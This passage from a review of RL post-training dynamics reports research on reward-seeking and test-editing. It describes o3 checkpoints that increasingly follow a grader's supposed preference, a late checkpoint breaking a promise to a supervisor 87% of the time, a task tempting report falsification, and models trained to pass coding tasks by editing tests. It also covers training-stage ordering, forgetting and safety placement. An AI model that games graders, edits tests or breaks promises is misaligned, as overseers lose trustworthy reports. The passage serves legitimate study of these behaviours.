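In a mixture, the overall change in a behaviour is the average of the changes in each environment, weighted by each environment's share of the prompts. If an update raises flattery by 4 percentage points in chat and lowers it by 1 point in mathematics, an equal mixture of the two shows a rise of 1.5 points. These figures show where flattery changed, but the developer still has to find out which part of the training caused the change, because chat data can affect how the model answers mathematics questions.

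Trait Selection Decomposition is a formal framework meant to identify such causes by measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, introduced it in December 2026 in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The measurements are intended to give researchers common ground for testing arguments about why traits spread, since those arguments have so far been mostly qualitative. Apollo Research reports that experiments with several RL pipelines and models support the framework. A developer could use such measurements to decide whether to change one environment's reward or the mixture as a whole.

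### Reward-seeking in o3

A reward-seeking model is hard to recognize because it behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. The work, by Apollo Research and OpenAI, used this procedure:

1. Write thousands of documents which state that the grader prefers one behaviour and that another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
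2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they show the behaviour.

If the model follows the grader, the two copies' behaviour will differ in the direction of the grader's supposed preference. The documents have to give the grader and users opposing preferences because a model that learns only about the grader may assume that users want the same thing. The documents describe only these preferences, so the model cannot copy an example of an AI obeying its grader.

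The researchers tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

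They then applied the method to four checkpoints from an RL run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. The behaviours were harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader more often when its preference conflicted with that of users, leadership or a fictional EU law. This increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. The results changed comparatively little when two of those other authorities conflicted with each other, whereas a general improvement in learning from documents would probably have affected both kinds of conflict.

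A more serious test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to finish a coding task.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken, grader said to reward task completion | Promise broken, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

In each condition, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A similar pattern appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports. The late checkpoint could be more honest than the early one or much less honest, depending on what it believed the grader rewarded. A safety test that reported only the 9% figure would not have shown this dependence.

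Training that rewards cheating can strengthen a model's tendency to shift towards the grader's preference. Redwood Research trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that learned to pass coding tasks by editing their tests. On one style choice, its average shift was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a version of Kimi K2.5 trained in the same way, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

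These experiments support the idea that RL can increase reward-seeking, but they do not test whether the variety of environments is the cause. All the o3 checkpoints came from one run, and the later ones had simply received more RL. A direct test would hold the amount of training constant and compare a narrow set of environments with a broad one.

### No such effect in OLMo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes a course project that tried to reproduce the result using OLMo 3's published checkpoints from before and after RL. The increase in reward-seeking did not appear.

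OLMo 3's RL may have been too short or too narrow to produce the habit, or reasoning about the grader may have given the model little advantage in its training environments. The test may also have missed the habit. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training settings many times before the results became reliable, and they warn that finding no effect in a new model could mean only that the setup did not suit that model. Running the same test on a version of OLMo 3 deliberately trained to please its grader would show whether the method can detect reward-seeking in OLMo 3.

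The same contrastive test could help explain OpenAI's results with beneficial traits, though neither study applied it to a trait-trained model. A model that scores higher on honesty tests after trait training may have become more honest, or it may have learned that graders reward honesty. If such a model still kept its promises after learning that the grader rewards task completion, that would be much better evidence of lasting honesty than another high score under a grader that rewards honesty.

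## What developers report from training complete models

Most of the controlled comparisons so far used small models and two to five objectives. Developers' technical reports describe complete models, some with more than a trillion parameters, that had to learn many more skills. Developers rarely repeat a full run with a different schedule, so even when a schedule produced a good model, the report can't establish that another schedule would have produced a worse one. Scores after each stage are more useful because they show which skills got worse during that stage, even without a comparison run.

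### Two early repairs

Developers saw these losses in the first chat models. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022, RL from human feedback (RLHF) lowered the model's scores on some standard language tests, such as answering questions about a passage. OpenAI reduced the losses by adding a pretraining term to the RL updates, so the model kept training on ordinary text while it was trained to produce responses that human raters preferred.

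Meta trained the chat version of Llama 2 in several rounds in 2023, using the best answers that recent versions of the model had produced. In one round, the developers used only samples from the round before, and the model became worse at writing rhyming lines. They then added the best samples from all earlier rounds and reported that this fixed the problem, but gave no figures. Too little rhyme in the newer data would have been enough to cause the loss, even if nothing in that data discouraged rhyming.

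Both repairs are forms of replay.

### One domain at a time

In *Nemotron-Cascade* (December 2025), Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on one RL domain at a time, moving from general to specialized domains. After SFT on a broad mixture, they applied RLHF, followed by RL on instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software repair, in that order.

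The developers used separate stages partly to save time. A program can check a mathematics answer almost instantly, but running code against its tests takes much longer, so a mixed batch takes as long as its slowest check. Separate stages also let the developers choose a different answer length and sampling temperature for each domain.

The table tracks the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. ArenaHard measures the quality of chat answers, IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions such as word limits, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether it can repair real software.

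| After this stage | ArenaHard | IFEval | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 71.7 | 66.3 | 71.6 | 56.7 | 30.2 |
| RLHF | 89.9 | 45.5 | 75.1 | 67.3 | 33.3 |
| Instruction following | 86.3 | 83.3 | 72.3 | 65.9 | 32.4 |
| Mathematics | 84.0 | 84.7 | 80.2 | 68.1 | 32.5 |
| Programming | 85.4 | 83.1 | 81.8 | 71.0 | 33.3 |
| Software repair | 85.8 | 83.7 | 81.4 | 71.4 | 38.5 |

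None of the last three stages lowered any of these scores by more than 2.3 points, and the final model kept 77% of the ArenaHard gain from RLHF. RLHF also raised the programming score by 10.6 points, although its data contained no programming problems. The developers attribute this gain to shorter, less repetitive answers.

Wang and colleagues give four reasons for expecting little forgetting:

- The model generates its own training answers, so it keeps producing old behaviours that still earn reward.
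- RL raises expected reward and does not force the model to match a particular answer.
- The rewards overlap, since less repetition and fewer invented facts help in most domains.
- The prompts differ between stages, and the general stages come first, so they cannot overwrite specialized skills.

The first reason is incomplete because mathematics prompts rarely bring out the way a model answers requests for advice, so the model neither practises that behaviour nor is rewarded for it during the mathematics stage. In the controlled comparisons, some RL runs also met the first two conditions, but the models still forgot a great deal.

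Wang and colleagues expect forgetting when two stages reward sharply conflicting behaviour on similar prompts. In their own results, for example, RLHF lowered the IFEval score by 20.8 points. They attribute the drop to training prompts that resembled the test's and to a reward model whose preferences could conflict with strict instructions.

The next stage carried the opposite risk. A program that checks only whether a summary has fewer than 300 words gives full reward to a bad summary of 250 words, and in early runs such a reward damaged chat quality. For the dedicated reasoning models, the developers therefore used

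reward = 1 + σ(z) if the answer follows every instruction, and 0 otherwise

where z is the score from the RLHF reward model, standardized within the group of answers to the same prompt. A compliant answer one standard deviation above the group's average earns 1.73, and one equally far below it earns 1.27. The instruction-following stage thus kept training on the RLHF objective, so the pipeline was partly joint at the point where its objectives conflicted most.

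The broad SFT stage probably also helped. The model already scored 71.6 on AIME 2025 before any RL, so the RL stages refined skills and answer formats that the base models in many of the controlled runs still had to learn.

The developers tried other orders but published no scores for them. Training instruction following before RLHF gave much worse results for a version of the model that can also answer without written reasoning. In an early study, they trained the model on mathematics and programming before RLHF, then found that running RLHF first gave mathematics training a better starting point and shortened it.

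### A different order in the next version

Three months later, NVIDIA's developers reversed the first two steps in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), training instruction following before RLHF. The new RLHF stage, which used a reward model that reasons before it scores, barely affected instruction following, but instruction-following training still harmed chat quality. Running RLHF later repaired that harm. The developers conclude that the best order depends on the model and its data, which agrees with the differences between Qwen and Llama in the controlled experiments.

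The developers trained some domains jointly and others in separate stages. One stage mixed 55% science questions, 30% tool use and 15% structured output, because these domains did not interfere with each other and took similar amounts of time to check. Long-context training got its own stage because mixing it with other domains lowered scores on unrelated tests.

A good order reduced forgetting but did not eliminate it. Some stages shortened the model's reasoning and could hurt mathematics, and RLHF could still weaken instruction following. The developers therefore added a repair stage between the multi-domain stage and RLHF, using on-policy distillation. In this method, the student, which is the model in training, writes an answer, and a teacher model scores each token:

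token score = log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is 1.10 and training makes the token more probable. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is −1.39 and training makes it less probable.

The three teachers were versions of the same model. The mathematics teacher was the checkpoint from before any RL, which shows that the developers wanted to recover an earlier ability. A second teacher had received only RLHF after SFT, and the third came from the instruction-following and multi-domain stages.

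Distillation raised the score on ArenaHard's hard prompts from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 updates, while RLHF from the same starting point reached 80.7 after 160. That comparison excludes the training of the RLHF teacher. Distillation is an efficient way to restore a skill if a checkpoint that has it already exists, but these figures don't show that it is a more efficient way to learn the skill initially.

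### Merging the stages

DeepSeek's developers trained for reasoning first, and later for reasoning and human preferences together. The pipeline in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used RL for reasoning, then SFT on reasoning and general data. A second RL stage then trained for helpfulness and harmlessness while continuing to refine reasoning.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) describes merging reasoning, agent tasks and human alignment into one RL stage, partly to avoid the forgetting that can occur in multi-stage training. The developers first trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, programming and search, then used the specialists' answers as training data for the final model. Models trained on that data scored only slightly below the specialists, and the joint RL stage effectively closed the gap.

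That is a better result for joint RL than Cai and colleagues obtained on Qwen, where training on mathematics and chat together did worse than training separate models. The difference may be because DeepSeek's model had already learned from a specialist in each domain before joint RL began. The developers also found that domains benefit from different KL penalties, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none, so using one penalty for every domain may hurt a joint run.

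NVIDIA's and DeepSeek's developers published opposite views on forgetting in the same month. Neither team reported a full run of the other's schedule, and the models differed in size, data and starting point, so the reports do not show which schedule causes less forgetting.

### Reasoning losses in Qwen3

The developers of Qwen3 trained reasoning first and general skills last. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages: SFT on long reasoning, RL on reasoning, SFT that adds answers without written reasoning, and RL on more than 20 general tasks. The table shows the 32-billion-parameter model in its reasoning mode.

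| Test | After reasoning RL | After SFT on both modes | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| Tool use | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |

Mathematics scores fell by 2.4 points in total and programming scores by 2.7, while general scores rose much more. The developers suggest that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialized ability, and they accepted the loss to make the model more versatile. AIME has only 30 problems, so its total decline amounts to less than one problem. The programming decline is somewhat better evidence of a loss because it continued through both stages.

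The losses occurred even though the developers used replay. For the SFT stage, they had the model answer its earlier reasoning problems again and trained it on selected answers. Similar self-written data caused little forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments, so the replay may have kept the losses small.

In both models, later training stages slightly weakened a skill learned earlier. Qwen3 lost some reasoning ability, and the NVIDIA model lost some chat quality. A developer could therefore train the least important skill first so that the loss falls there, but this wouldn't prevent the loss.

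The order of training may not fully explain Qwen3's loss in reasoning performance. Wang and colleagues note that its developers later returned to separate models for reasoning and direct answers, and that the dedicated reasoning models did significantly better. Adding a second mode might weaken reasoning somewhat under any schedule. But this loss is not inevitable, since NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter model with both modes scored within 1.3 points of the reasoning-only version on AIME 2025 and within 0.3 on LiveCodeBench v6.

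### Training specialists and combining them

Several developers in 2026 avoided choosing an order for the RL domains. They trained a separate specialist for each domain and then distilled all of them into one model. The pipeline in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each domain with SFT.
2. Train each copy further with RL, using that domain's prompts and rewards.
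3. Have a single student model write answers to prompts from all the domains.
4. At each token, compare the student's probabilities with those of the relevant specialist.
5. Update the student to bring its probabilities closer to the specialist's.

The student minimizes

L = Σ wᵢ KL(π_student ‖ π_specialist i)

where wᵢ is the weight on specialist i. DeepSeek's developers used more than ten specialists.

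The developers compare probabilities over the whole vocabulary because comparing only the token the student wrote gives a noisy signal. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the student gives each 50% while the specialist gives them 90% and 10%. The KL divergence is 0.51, but an estimate from one sampled token would be −0.59 or 1.61, depending on the token. These estimates average to the correct value, but the developers found that such noise often makes training unstable. NVIDIA's developers used the single-token version and kept training stable by raising the learning rate gradually.

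The last step is joint training with new targets, which has two likely advantages over joint RL. Every objective uses the same measure, so developers no longer have to balance a mathematics reward of 0 or 1 against a chat score on another scale. The student also gets feedback on every token of its own answers. But the student still has one set of parameters, so learning from the mathematics specialist can change how it chats.

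This distillation stage entirely replaced the mixed RL stage of DeepSeek-V3.2. The developers had chosen mixed RL in 2025 to avoid forgetting, but in 2026 they said that distillation avoids the performance loss often seen with mixed RL. Their account of the change includes no matched comparison of the two methods, and the new model also had a different architecture and more pretraining.

Other developers use similar pipelines. In *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), each prompt goes to exactly one of twelve specialist teachers. The teachers have 250 billion parameters each and did not all fit in GPU memory, so the developers kept one loaded and swapped in the others as needed. In *Motif 3* (2026), seven specialists train a student that starts from a general SFT model. Both teams left out the original rewards during distillation. The Solar developers argue that adding them would be largely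 redundant, because RL had already built them into each specialist's behaviour.

Sending each prompt to one specialist prevents contradictory targets, but some prompts need two specialists. If a harmful request appears during a coding task, a specialist trained only to write code may carry it out.

### Where safety training sits

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of safety in such a pipeline. It describes two teachers trained from the same pretrained model. One learned agent tasks, coding and reasoning through a very large RL run. The other, the alignment teacher, learned safety, honesty about its own knowledge, instruction following and conversation. On-policy distillation then merged the two.

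Safety examples made up 1.6% of the alignment teacher's SFT data. About 58% of that data was also in the agentic teacher's SFT set, which made the later merge faster. The safety part of RL used one harmless task for every five harmful ones, to discourage unnecessary refusals. It covered single questions, long conversations, attempts to trick the model, and tasks with tools. The tool tasks trained the alignment teacher to recognize harmful requests in the kind of work the agentic teacher handles.

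The merged model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Comparing these figures with each teacher's scores on the same test would show how much safety the merge preserved.

Reflection's developers also studied which behaviours from SFT survive RL. They used an equation of the same form as the toy model of reward-seeking, with the difference in reward measured in standard deviations. Using measurements from the start of RL, they correctly predicted whether particular bad habits would grow or shrink under different rewards. They also used a related equation to predict gains in the reward itself across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains.

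Developers can check a later training stage before running it by comparing the rewards that careful and careless answers earn on its prompts. If careful answers earn less, developers can expect caution to decline, and they can change the reward. The check covers only behaviours that those prompts bring out, so it could miss a loss of refusals during a mathematics-only stage.

The reports place training on safety or human preferences at very different points.

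| Model | Where this training sits |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | In the last RL stage, together with reasoning |
| Nemotron-Cascade | In SFT and the first RL stage, before four specialized stages |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Inside one RL stage with reasoning and agent tasks |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | In SFT and RLHF, before long-context, programming and software stages |
| Beam | In a separate alignment teacher, merged by distillation |

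NVIDIA's developers published scores for each training stage of the first Nemotron-Cascade, and chat quality mostly held up through the four later stages. The tests didn't include harmful requests, so the scores don't show whether refusals held up too.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have generally not described their post-training stages in comparable detail, so outsiders cannot tell where safety training happens in the pipelines for their leading models. OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits shows that the company has tested safety data in an RL mixture, but not that it trains its released models that way.
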